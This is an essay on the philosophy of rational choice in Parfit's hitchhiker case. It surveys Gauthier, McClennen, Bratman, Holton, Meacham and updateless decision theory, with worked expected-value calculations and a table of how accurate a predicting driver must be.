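A promiser who moves second has an easier condition to meet. The truster has already helped, so she can't exploit him, and the fraction that contains *r* drops out of the condition. Let *p* now be the chance that the driver picks up a traveller who would pay, and *q* the chance that she picks up one who would refuse. Then *p*/*q* only has to exceed (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′), which is what a traveller gains from a free ride divided by what he gains from a ride he pays for. In the hitchhiker case that threshold is $1,000,000 divided by $999,000, or about 1.001. If the driver judges travellers correctly 99 times in 100, *p*/*q* is 99.

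Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's model shows constraint to be rational only for a single agent who enters a population that follows simple rules instead of making rational choices. If two rational agents face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

Using the numbers above, let *p* be 0.8 and *q* be 0.2, and suppose that two people each pick a disposition before they meet. If the other person picks constraint, constraint is worth 0.60 and straightforward maximising 0.47. If the other person picks straightforward maximising, constraint is worth 0.27 and straightforward maximising 0.33. Each does best to match the other, so two straightforward maximisers have no reason to change unless they change together.

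Franssen's objection does less damage to the case for being a payer in the desert. The driver more or less follows a simple rule, taking people she thinks will pay and leaving the rest, so the traveller can work out which disposition suits him without asking which one she will choose.

### From the disposition to the act

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit points out that he and Gauthier agree that people should acquire dispositions that are good for them on the whole. They disagree about whether it is rational to act on such a disposition when doing so is worse for the person.

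Gauthier's early principle was that it is rational for a person to act on a disposition he acquired because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better. Parfit tested this with a case about threats. Two men who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb and becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He plans to enslave the other man by threatening to blow them both up. The other man can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who disregards threats whatever the consequences, because threatening him would then be pointless. He becomes one, but one day the man with the bomb has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the other man gives him a coconut.

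The threat-ignorer's disposition was a reasonable bet, so under Gauthier's principle it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this and wrote "We are unmoved." In the 1990s he adopted a revised test, under which an agent need not act on a disposition that it knows has made its life go worse. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't been a threat-ignorer. The disposition gave him extra years and so has been good for him on balance, which means that even under the revised test he should now keep the coconut and die.

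Gauthier also held that the drugged man in the robbery had a rational disposition, and that the acts it produced were therefore rational. He added that these acts were good for the man because they persuaded the robber that threats were useless. Parfit replied by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, and he may do them because he believes they are irrational. But they come from a disposition that benefits him, so Gauthier has to call them rational.

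The burnt manuscripts are the hardest case for the unrestricted principle, but they differ from the traveller's payment. The traveller gets his ride because he is going to pay, or at least because the driver thinks he will. The man gained nothing from the prospect of burning the manuscripts, since the robber was reacting to the drug. Gauthier could limit his principle to acts whose prospect brought the benefit, which would exclude burning the manuscripts and keep the payment. But this wouldn't exclude the islander's fatal refusal over the coconut, because he stayed free by being someone who would refuse.

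### Dropping the disposition after the ride

The coconut case depends on bad luck, but a simpler objection applies when everything goes to plan. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why an agent should keep the disposition once it has induced others to cooperate. If he moves second, he can then become a straightforward maximiser without losing anything. Acquiring this new disposition is now best for him, so by Gauthier's own principle it is rational to act on it and refuse to pay.

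Parfit similarly argues that Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy is good for people while they are negotiating agreements. People who are always negotiating the next agreement when they have to keep the last one have reason to stay trustworthy. The traveller isn't negotiating another agreement when he reaches town, so he would do best to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to walk past the cash machine.

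Gauthier might answer that a trustworthy person can't do this. He says something similar in reply to Hume's sensible knave, writing that a person with the right disposition "is not able, given her disposition, to take advantage" of the exceptions to honesty. Parfit replies that this wouldn't make what she does rational. If the islander couldn't bring himself to hand over the coconut, his inability might excuse him, but it wouldn't make dying rational.

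MacIntosh thinks the trouble is that it's unclear what the disposition is. It might be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever he prefers at the time. The traveller then pays, but MacIntosh doubts that the payment is rational or even voluntary. Or the disposition might be a new preference for keeping agreements with people who share it, strong enough to outweigh the money. The traveller then pays because he most wants to, so he isn't constraining himself. MacIntosh prefers this second reading, although he admits that much of what Gauthier writes conflicts with it.

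Neither reading gives the traveller in the original case a reason to pay. A mechanism that forces him to pay is a form of binding, which the case rules out, and a new preference would change the dollar figures. To defend paying at a loss of $1,000, Gauthier needs an agent who is free to refuse, still values the money as before, and pays because he judges it rational. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes that Gauthier never specifies the mechanism agents would use to constrain their future choices, and that this part of his theory has drawn the most scepticism.

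### Gauthier's defence

Gauthier argued that people do better if they accept his view of rationality. Kavka's puzzle suggests why this might be so. Someone who believes that paying would be irrational may be unable to intend to pay without hypnosis or some other trick, but could simply decide to pay if they believed it would be rational. Gauthier made this claim about nuclear deterrence, holding that a nation couldn't intend to retaliate if it believed that retaliating would be irrational.

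But a belief can be useful and false. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agrees that the rewards wouldn't make the beliefs true. Parfit adds that the demon might reward people for believing that only someone named Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally. So the traveller's need to believe that he should pay gives him a motive to acquire the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

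Gauthier's better argument came out of an exchange with the philosopher David Lewis in the 1980s. Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, because the intention might prevent the attack, but he denied that retaliating would be rational if the attack came anyway. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Calling an action irrational means saying that the agent should not perform it, which someone who endorses the policy can't consistently say.

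This is stronger than the claim about useful beliefs because it appeals to what the agent is committed to when he makes his plan. Suppose that the traveller compares "pay if in town" with "refuse if in town" and endorses paying. He knows that he will already have had the ride when the time comes to pay, and he counts the $1,000 in the comparison. If he later says that paying is irrational, he has to explain what was wrong with a comparison that included this payment.

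Parfit answers that the acts are not necessary to the policy. The traveller got his ride because of his disposition, and the payment is an unwelcome side effect of having it. He can agree that things should be such that he will pay, as he might accept any other bad effect of a good policy, and still think that paying is irrational. Gauthier says that someone whose threat has failed to deter has reason to retaliate, because the value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit responds, "So what?" Her willingness may have been valuable, but he sees no reason for her to act on it now.

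Parfit's description suits the toxin puzzle well. The billionaire pays for an intention, and if the woman manages to form it, drinking adds nothing except a day's illness. The description suits the hitchhiker less well as the driver predicts travellers' behaviour more accurately. If the driver never errs, nobody reaches town and then refuses to pay, so the traveller can't have the ride without the payment, even though the payment doesn't cause the ride. Parfit can still say that only the effects of paying matter when the traveller decides. But that restates the bygones principle, which Gauthier meant his argument to challenge.

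## The 1990s: whether an earlier plan gives a later reason

In the 1990s several philosophers asked whether making a plan in the desert gives the traveller a reason to carry it out, even though he would choose otherwise if he considered the matter afresh. Gauthier's early argument was about dispositions, which a person may simply have, whereas a plan is something the traveller makes and can recall at the cash machine.

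### Three ways to treat a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) compares three kinds of agent. A myopic agent does whatever he prefers at the moment, without considering what he will want later. A sophisticated agent predicts his later preferences and makes only plans he expects to want to carry out. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and makes his later choices conform to it.

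McClennen discusses an earlier article by the economist Robert Strotz, which distinguished myopic from sophisticated choice and was largely about people who overvalue consumption in the near future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes such a person. She wants to save for retirement, but whenever a chance to save comes close, she prefers one more trivial indulgence. If she is myopic, she keeps planning to save and never does. If she is sophisticated, she might have her employer move the money into a pension before she can touch it, and pay a fee if necessary. If she is resolute, she saves without any such arrangement and avoids the fee.

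The three agents differ more clearly in the hitchhiker case. A myopic traveller sincerely plans to pay because he hasn't thought about what he will want in town. A sophisticated traveller foresees that he will refuse, so he stays in the desert unless he can bind himself to pay. A resolute traveller plans to pay, gets his ride and hands over the $1,000.

McClennen's analysis also shows what each kind of traveller gives up. One might want an agent to do what he planned, to plan what he would choose if he could settle everything at the outset, and to choose at each later point as if the decision began there. The traveller can't satisfy all three conditions. If he is myopic, he doesn't do what he planned. If he is sophisticated, he does what he planned, but he plans to refuse, although he would choose to pay if he could settle everything in the desert. If he is resolute, he pays, which he wouldn't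 do if the decision began in town.

### Separability

The resolute traveller breaks a condition called separability. It requires an agent at any later point in a sequence of choices to choose the same thing they would choose if the rest of the sequence were a new problem, with nothing before it.

Suppose a man who has never been in the desert is standing at a cash machine when a stranger tells him that he may give her $1,000 if he likes. If he did, he would be $1,000 worse off and nothing else would change. The traveller in town has the same options with the same consequences. The man at the cash machine has no reason to hand over the money, so if separability is correct, the traveller has none either.

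The argument for separability is that the past can matter to a choice only through its future effects, such as a lawsuit, and the figures can include those. This applies the bygones principle to a sequence of choices.

McClennen objects that this rules out commitment. Under separability, the plan the traveller made in the desert has no force in town unless he approves it again by considering only what lies ahead. If he does approve it, he would have done the same thing without the plan. Such an agent can predict his own conduct and arrange his circumstances so that he will later want to do the right thing, but his decision today can't give him a reason to act tomorrow.

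In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) extends the complaint to the rules of social practices, which Rawls had discussed in the 1950s. On the standard theory of rational choice, a rule is at most a maxim, which agents drop when following it is no longer to their advantage. People who reason this way get a second-best outcome, although they would all gain if they treated the rule as a constraint. Hume's two farmers, for example, would each be $400 better off if both were resolute and each knew the other was.

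The case for resolute choice therefore rests on its results. The resolute traveller starts with the same preferences as the sophisticated one and ends up $999,000 better off. He also does better than a sophisticated traveller who buys a binding device, by the price of the device. But MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier applies here too, since an agent who was resolute only until he reached town would do better still. McClennen would have to answer that nobody can plan to be resolute only until then, because that is a plan to refuse to pay.

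McClennen also raised the possibility that an agent who didn't think ahead could be guided by what he would have resolved to do if he had. Suppose the traveller was unconscious at the roadside, and a driver who knew him well took him to town because she judged that he would pay. He made no promise or plan, but he can see that he would have planned to pay. If this counts as a reason to pay, it doesn't come from anything he decided, and the view is already close to one on which agents choose policies.

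### The bootstrapping objection

Many philosophers doubt that plans or intentions can create reasons. John Broome asked how someone with no reason to do something could give himself one merely by intending to do it. If a man decides for no reason to count the bricks in a wall, it is hard to believe that he now has a reason to count them. This is called the bootstrapping objection because the man would be pulling himself up by his own bootstraps.

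The objection is awkward because intentions do seem to make some difference. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, holds that forming an intention makes it rational to follow through later, even if you would drop the intention if you deliberated again. He finds it hard to understand how this is possible, since one would expect the person acting to decide what it is rational for him to do.

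One explanation is that an intention involves a desire. Mintoff points out in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that Robert Audi's account implies that if you adopt an intention to mow someone's lawn, you come to want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. If desires give reasons, you then have a very good reason to mow it. Mintoff doubts that such accounts succeed. They wouldn't help the traveller anyway, because a new desire to pay that outweighed the money would change the dollar figures in the case.

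Bootstrapping is a serious problem for the view that merely having a plan is a reason to carry it out. It is less serious for the view Gauthier developed in the 1990s, that the plan matters because of what the agent gained by adopting it.

### Gauthier's revised test

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, returns to Hume's farmers. In his version, the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, and he will get help with his harvest only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will return it. Gauthier prefers "assurance" to "promise" because he wants to leave morality out of the example. To be sincere, the farmer must intend to return the help and believe that he will.

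Gauthier imagines an objector who suggests that the weight of a reason can change. Before the harvest, the farmer gives most weight to the fact that returning the help is part of the best course of action he can choose, but afterwards he gives more weight to the burden of the work. Gauthier replies that the farmer can foresee this change, so he still can't sincerely say that he will help.

The objector then argues, like Parfit, that the farmer should convince himself that returning the help is rational, although it isn't. Gauthier thinks this looks attractive because of a supposed parallel between acting and believing. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, and the objector assumes that whether an act is rational doesn't either, but depends only on whether it is the best act available from now on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this. He proposes to judge a way of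 deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up, and to call an act rational if the best way of deliberating selects it. This is a better answer to the example of the demon who rewards false beliefs than Gauthier had in the 1980s, because he no longer argues from the usefulness of a belief to its truth. But it won't persuade someone who thinks that the standard for acts is independent of how anyone deliberates.

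Gauthier still has to say which assurances an agent should honour, since some are foolish. Suppose a man promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. Gauthier thinks it is clearly rational to break the promise if missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the acquaintance.

Gauthier thinks it would be too lenient to require an agent to honour only the assurances that it was rational to give. In his example, a man mistakenly offers $100 for an object when he should have realised that the owner would take $50. If mistakes of this sort released him from his offers, he could take the object and pay nothing, and a seller who knew this would be foolish to deal with him.

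His solution is that an agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, he expects doing so to leave him better off than if he had never given it. If the object is worth $120 to the buyer, paying $100 leaves him $20 ahead, so he should pay, even though he would have done better with a lower offer. The man who promised to meet his acquaintance would have done better to promise nothing, so he can break the promise and prepare for his interview.

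By this test, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, even though he would now be better off refusing. He loses $1,000 by paying, but if he had given the driver no assurance, he would have died in the desert, a loss valued at $1,000,000. The man who decided to count bricks gets no such reason from his decision, because he gained nothing by making it.

By this test, the woman in the toxin puzzle should also drink the toxin, because after a day's illness she is $999,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier notes that she would surely agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to deliver the toxin at eight in the morning, if nothing else would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink achieves the same result without the unpleasant night. He answers the charge that drinking the toxin is mad by saying that it is mad not to be the sort of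 person who would drink it.

### Threats that have failed

Gauthier had to abandon part of his earlier view because the test gives a different result for threats. In his example, two farmers share a lane to the public road. One proposes to stop helping with its upkeep, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if he does.

Suppose the lane is worth $1,000 a year to each farmer and costs $600 a year to maintain. If they share the cost, each gains $700. If one maintains it alone, he gains $400 and the other gains the full $1,000. If nobody maintains it, neither gains anything. The threat is worth making if it works, since it protects $300 a year. But if the neighbour ignores it, letting the lane decay would leave the first farmer with nothing, whereas without the threat he would have maintained the lane alone and gained $400. Under the test, he should therefore drop the threat and maintain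 the lane.

People who give an assurance hope they will have to honour it, because that means the other person has helped, whereas people who make a threat hope they will never have to carry it out. Someone deciding whether to carry out a threat already knows that it hasn't worked, so it has brought him no benefit to weigh against what he would lose by carrying it out.

The same is true of a nation that threatened nuclear retaliation and suffered an attack anyway. The threat has brought it nothing, and retaliating would harm it further, leaving it worse off than if it had never made the threat. A rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had argued against Lewis in defence of such retaliation, and he concedes that if the new account is correct, that defence was mistaken.

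He then qualifies the result by allowing the test to apply to whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating this time may cost more than it gains, but if the firm would still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, Gauthier thinks it should retaliate. But no policy can rationally include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would lose more if carried out than the policy had gained. He suspects that any threat would be irrational among fully rational people. Later writers reopened that question for agents who choose policies.

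### Assurances that turn out badly

In Gauthier's test, the agent looks back to the start of the plan, but using what it knows now. The test therefore differs from choosing the policy that was best ex ante, and the difference appears when an assurance is a gamble.

Gauthier supposes that a farmer's life will go at level 5 without his neighbour's help. If they help each other, it will go at level 8 with a probability of 0.8 and at level 0 with a probability of 0.2, and he will learn which before he has to return the help. His expected level from exchanging help is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, returning the help will leave him at 0, and he would have done better to give no assurance. Under the test, he should then refuse to return the help.

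His neighbour can foresee this. She gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. If he will return it only when he is lucky, she can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, so she doesn't help, and he stays at 5. An agent who follows the policy that was best ex ante would return the help even after bad luck. She would then help, because she could count on getting 10, and he would average 6.4.

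The hitchhiker case can be changed to have the same structure. Suppose there was a 95% chance that a free rescue party would have reached the traveller soon after the driver did, and that he will learn in town whether it came. Under Gauthier's test, he pays the driver only if it didn't come. She gains $900 if he pays and loses $100 if he refuses, so she expects to lose $50 by stopping, and she drives on. He then has a 5% chance of dying, which is as bad as losing $50,000. If he could have assured her that he would pay regardless of what he learned, he would have got the ride for $1,000.

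Gauthier once held a view that allowed such assurances. On that view, it was rational for an agent to carry out a commitment if making it had been rational given what he knew at the time. Gauthier gave this up because the agent has since learned that the commitment did him no good, and carrying it out seems to disregard this. He acknowledges that, as a result, an agent can't sincerely give some assurances that would benefit him. He also doubts that any account of reasons could make an agent's acts look best from every point in time. If he is right, the choice between his test and policy choice depends on whether the prospects at the start or the results so far should take priority. Gauthier's appeal to new knowledge has some force, but an act theorist can use it against him, since the traveller in town has also learned that he is already safe.

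### Bratman's regret test

Michael Bratman agreed with McClennen and Gauthier that plans matter after people make them, but disagreed with both about the toxin. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999) begins with why people plan. They have limited time and attention for reasoning, so they can't keep starting from scratch, and they need to predict what they will do in order to coordinate with others and with themselves. Plans help with both only if they are fairly stable.

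Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, sets out the two cases that Bratman uses to decide how stable intentions should be. One is the toxin puzzle. In the other, Ann enjoys a good book after dinner but can't concentrate on it if she has drunk more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. Each evening, after her first beer, she prefers a second, and after dinner she again prefers the book. She knows all this in advance.

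Bratman thinks that Ann should stick to one beer and that the woman should not drink the toxin. Sophisticated choice gives the wrong answer about Ann, because she can't plan on one beer if she knows she will want two. Resolute choice gives the right answer about Ann but implies that the woman should drink. Bratman objects that resolute choice overlooks the agent's position in time, since on the day she controls whether she drinks but not whether the money arrived.

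He proposes that the agent consider how she will see the plan once it is over. If she would be glad to have followed it, and would wish she had if she hadn't, then other things being equal she should follow it, even though she now prefers not to. Ann's plan passes this test because she will regret a second beer after dinner. The woman's plan to drink the toxin fails because drinking it would make her ill for nothing, while leaving it would let her keep both her money and her health, with nothing to regret.

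*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) explains why future regret should count before it happens, using a diner whose second glass of wine would spoil an evening's work. Planners normally identify with how they will see things later, so the diner has grounds to discount a preference that he knows he will soon disown. To avoid bootstrapping, Bratman says that having a policy of drinking one glass doesn't give the diner a further reason to stop at one. It only puts the burden of proof on whoever would abandon the policy. A present preference normally meets that burden, and ignoring it would be "policy worship". The diner's preference for a second glass doesn't meet the burden, because he expects to regret acting on it.

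We can apply the test to the hitchhiker by considering how he would see his choice a week later, at home. If he paid, he is $1,000 poorer and knows that he was already safe when he did it. If he refused, he has the $1,000 and doesn't wish he had paid, because the figures already include any guilt. By this test, he should therefore refuse. His case resembles the toxin puzzle rather than Ann's dinner, because his preference for keeping the money will not pass.

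He will certainly be glad that he was going to pay, because that got him the ride. But Bratman's test concerns how the agent would feel about following or abandoning the plan from his present position, and once he is at the cash machine, he gets home whether or not he pays.

Bratman also argues that the diner's one-glass policy represents where he stands as a person better than his wish for another glass "just this once", because the policy organises many evenings and the wish concerns only one. A traveller who had always made a point of paying his debts could say the same about a passing wish to keep the $1,000. But the figures already include whatever he values about being someone who pays, and refusing still comes out ahead.

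Someone who knows that he follows the regret test can't sincerely tell the driver that he will pay, so he ends up like the sophisticated traveller. Alberts makes a related complaint about the toxin. He reads Bratman as saying that a rational agent would form the intention on Monday and drop it on Wednesday, and he objects, much as Kavka did, that she can't form it if she expects to drop it. If that is right, she won't get the million if she follows the regret test. Bratman's test is a good account of willpower, but it doesn't help a promiser who will never regret breaking his word.

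### Holton on not reopening the question

Richard Holton suggested that people resist temptation by not reconsidering their resolutions. On his view, a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to be deflected from the first. He thinks weakness of will is being too ready to abandon one's resolutions, rather than acting against one's judgement.

Holton's reason is that temptation often changes a person's judgement. When a smoker who has resolved to give up lights a cigarette, he has usually come to think that this one would be all right. If temptation has corrupted his judgement, he can't rely on that judgement to resist it, and it may be rational for him not to reconsider his resolution, even though he would change his mind if he did.

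This differs from resolute choice, since McClennen's agent can reconsider and still follow the plan. It also avoids bootstrapping, because the smoker doesn't weigh reasons at all and so doesn't count his resolution as an extra reason against the cigarette. Bratman had defended something similar, arguing that people can judge their habits of not reconsidering by their long-run results, but he limited this to cases in which the person really doesn't reconsider.

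A traveller could pay in this way by resolving in the desert to pay, then walking to the cash machine and handing over the money without giving it another thought. The habit of treating such questions as closed has just saved his life, so it is hard to call the habit irrational. But suppose his wife rings while he is at the machine and asks why he is giving $1,000 to a stranger. Once he thinks about it, he needs an answer, and his judgement isn't clouded like the smoker's, because being in town doesn't make him worse at reasoning. Holton's view explains how a sensible person might come to pay, but it doesn't show how he could defend paying if he thought it over. The clever agents Yudkowsky and Soares describe have already thought it over in the desert.

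### Gustafsson's criticism of resolute choice

A later objection to resolute choice comes from arguments about people with circular preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He owns a C and has $100. He pays a dollar to swap the C for a B, another to swap the B for an A, and a third to swap the A for a C. He then has a C again, but only $97. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that such preferences are irrational.

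In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under risk. Resolute choice threatens the whole project because, if Alex can resolve to stop after two exchanges and keep to his plan, he will never pay three dollars for nothing, whatever his preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead, if the exploiter is persistent, but not on a resolute chooser.

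Gustafsson rejects this defence, arguing that a policy of sticking to plans has disadvantages of its own. After two exchanges, for example, Alex has an A and $98 but would rather have a C and $97. If he is resolute, he turns down the trade he prefers simply because he planned to. The traveller at the cash machine does the same when he gives up $1,000 that he would rather keep.

Gustafsson's criticism creates a problem for using resolute choice to defend people who repay drivers, though it isn't aimed at them. The traveller's preferences aren't circular, so he faces no money pump. But if every rational agent can stick to a plan against his present preferences, money pumps show much less about which preferences are rational. Anyone who finds money-pump arguments convincing therefore has a reason to accept separability, under which the traveller should refuse to pay.

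A defender of paying could avoid this consequence by claiming less than McClennen did. Alex's plan protects him from his own later preferences, but no one gives him anything in the expectation that he will refuse the third exchange. The traveller gets his ride because the driver has predicted, usually correctly, what he will do in town. The defender could hold that an agent should judge a choice from an earlier standpoint only when someone else's accurate prediction of that choice helped bring about his present situation. This defence would not require agents to have a general power to bind themselves by planning, but it would have to explain why a prediction should matter once the person who made it has already acted.

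## From 2004 to 2017: choosing a policy instead of an act

Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has to explain why the driver's prediction still matters after the driver has acted on it. Between 2004 and 2017, several writers developed the answer that the traveller should judge policies by their prospects before the ride and then follow the best one at the cash machine. Part of this work came out of a dispute about what to blame when an agent follows CDT or EDT correctly and still ends up badly off.

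### Blaming the lack of a binding device

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blamed the agent's inability to bind himself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells a case from their 2004 article. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10.

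Suppose Eve believes that taking one piece has no bearing on what she does about the others. One piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so whatever she does later, she is slightly better off for taking this one. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or very nearly 1 by stopping after a hundred.

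If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only a hundred pieces, both theories would allow it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that she had reasoned well, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

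Under this principle, the hitchhiker case would not count against CDT or EDT. A traveller following either theory would sign an irrevocable payment order if he could, and he would survive. If he died in the desert because he had no such order to sign, his death would show only that it is useful to be able to bind oneself in advance.

Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that a case in which Eve can bind herself is a different one, because she has more options, and that good advice there doesn't excuse bad advice in the original case. He compares this to a story in which a man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting for him. If the man could toss a coin whose fall Death couldn't foresee, he would have an even chance of living. This gives him good reason to want such a coin, but he still needs to know what to do if he doesn't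 have one.

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that if every possible theory led unbound agents to disaster, it would be unfair to hold this against any one of them. But he thinks some theories avoid the disaster, and he constructs one.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends the act that the agent would have bound himself to perform if he had been able to. It compares comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and a decision problem consists of his beliefs at the time, what he values and the options open to him. The value of a strategy *CS* is

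CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) · *iu*(*w*).

The sum runs over all the ways *w* the world might be. For each one, *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is the agent's initial degree of belief that the world is that way, supposing that he follows the strategy, and *iu*(*w*) is how much he initially values it. The agent then does whatever the best strategy assigns to the problem he faces.

Meacham points out that this requires no willpower, plan or foresight. McClennen's resolute traveller pays because he is keeping to a plan he made. A traveller who follows cohesive decision theory pays even if he never considered being lost in a desert before it happened, because paying is part of the strategy that was best from the start.

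Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by his initial beliefs when he has newer ones. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, they are assuming that the standard theory is right. He defends his own theory by arguing that it gives intuitively correct advice where the standard theories don't. This won't convince anyone whose intuition is that a traveller already in town should keep his money. But Meacham is right that an agent who follows the theory still takes account of what he has learned. The agent's current beliefs are part of the decision problem, so a strategy can assign one act to a traveller who believes he is in town and another to one who believes he is still in the desert.

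He prefers to interpret "initial" beliefs as those an agent ought to have with no evidence, because choosing the beliefs a person happened to have first seems arbitrary.

The theory has some odd consequences, as Meacham admits. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will probably drink if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. It evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, however much she doubts that she will. This is less of a problem for the traveller, who is already at the machine and has only one thing left to do.

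### The updateless algorithm

Wei Dai had published a similar idea a year earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code, *S*, and receives an input, *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI has to choose an output, *Y*. Dai proposes that it work out what would follow if *S* returned *Y* when given *X*.

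To do this, the AI treats the world as a program that runs *S*. Other parts of the world may also run *S*, or a different program that always gives the same output, so they return whatever *S* returns. The AI works out the consequences of each possible output in every program that the world might be, weights them by how probable each program was to begin with, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

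The hitchhiker case can be written as a short program. In the desert, the driver tries to work out what *S* returns on the input "in town, already rescued". If she concludes that it returns "pay", she drives the traveller to town, where he runs *S* on that input. If she concludes that it returns "refuse", she drives on and he never runs *S* on that input. The output therefore affects what happens both through her prediction and through what he does at the cash machine.

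Dai's original rule picks an output for one input at a time, which causes trouble when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose an agent will see either a red card or a blue card, and wins a prize only if a predictor finds that it would say different words on seeing the two colours. An agent that chooses its word for red alone has to guess what it would say for blue. If it chooses both words together, it can simply pick two different ones. A comment below Dai's post describes a table containing the best output for every input the agent might receive, from which the agent reads off the entry for the input it has actually received. Updateless decision theory (UDT) in this form is an algorithm with four steps:

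1. List every policy, that is, every map from observations to acts.
2. Work out the expected utility of each policy from the beliefs held before any observation, including the effects of other people's predictions of what the policy prescribes.
3. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Find the act that this policy assigns to the present observation, and perform it.

In symbols, the agent chooses the policy *π* that maximises Σ *P*(*w* ; *π*) · *U*(*w*), where *P*(*w* ; *π*) is the prior probability of *w* if the agent has policy *π*, and *U*(*w*) is the utility of *w*. When it observes *o*, it performs *π*(*o*).

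The traveller's two policies can be scored by counting dying in the desert as zero, the ride as a benefit *B* of $1,000,000, and paying as a cost *C* of $1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the driver judges a traveller correctly, assumed to be the same for payers and refusers. A payer gets the ride if she judges him correctly, so paying is worth *p*(*B* − *C*). A refuser gets it only if she makes a mistake, so refusing is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. If *p* is 0.99, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

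### Why seeing the town does not change the answer

The algorithm uses the observation *o* only at the last step, after the agent has compared the policies using the beliefs it held before it observed anything. A traveller who repeats the calculation at the cash machine therefore gets $989,010 and $10,000 again, and pays.

Dai gives an example in which an agent that never updates its beliefs behaves exactly like one that does. Balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards well-judged probabilities. The best answer is 0.5 before the first draw and, if the first ball is red, 4/9 before the second, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. An agent can find these answers without updating by choosing the map from past draws to predictions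 that has the highest average score over every order in which the balls might come out. That map gives 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary updating does.

So an updateless agent uses its observations only to find out which entry of its policy applies. This makes no difference for the urn, because nobody chose the order of the balls by predicting what the agent would say, but it matters greatly in the hitchhiker case, because the driver decides whether to take the traveller to town by predicting what he will do there.

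The traveller also doesn't have to believe anything false. He knows that he is safe and that keeping the money won't send him back to the desert. The $10,000 figure measures how good a policy of refusing was, not what will happen if he walks away. The dispute with an act theorist is over whether he should still be guided by that figure.

### How accurate the driver has to be

Paying is the better policy when *p*(*B* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*B*. Rearranging gives

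*C*/*B* < (2*p* − 1)/*p*.

In the hitchhiker case, *C*/*B* is 0.001, so *p* only has to exceed about 0.50025, which is barely better than a coin toss. At that level of accuracy, a payer gets the ride about 0.05 percentage points more often than a refuser, which is worth $500 to him. He also pays the $1,000 about half the time, which costs him $500 on average and cancels the gain.

| Driver's accuracy | Value of paying $1,000 | Value of refusing | Highest fare worth paying |
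|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $509,490 | $490,000 | $39,216 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 | $333,333 |
| 75% | $749,250 | $250,000 | $666,667 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 | $989,899 |
| 100% | $999,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

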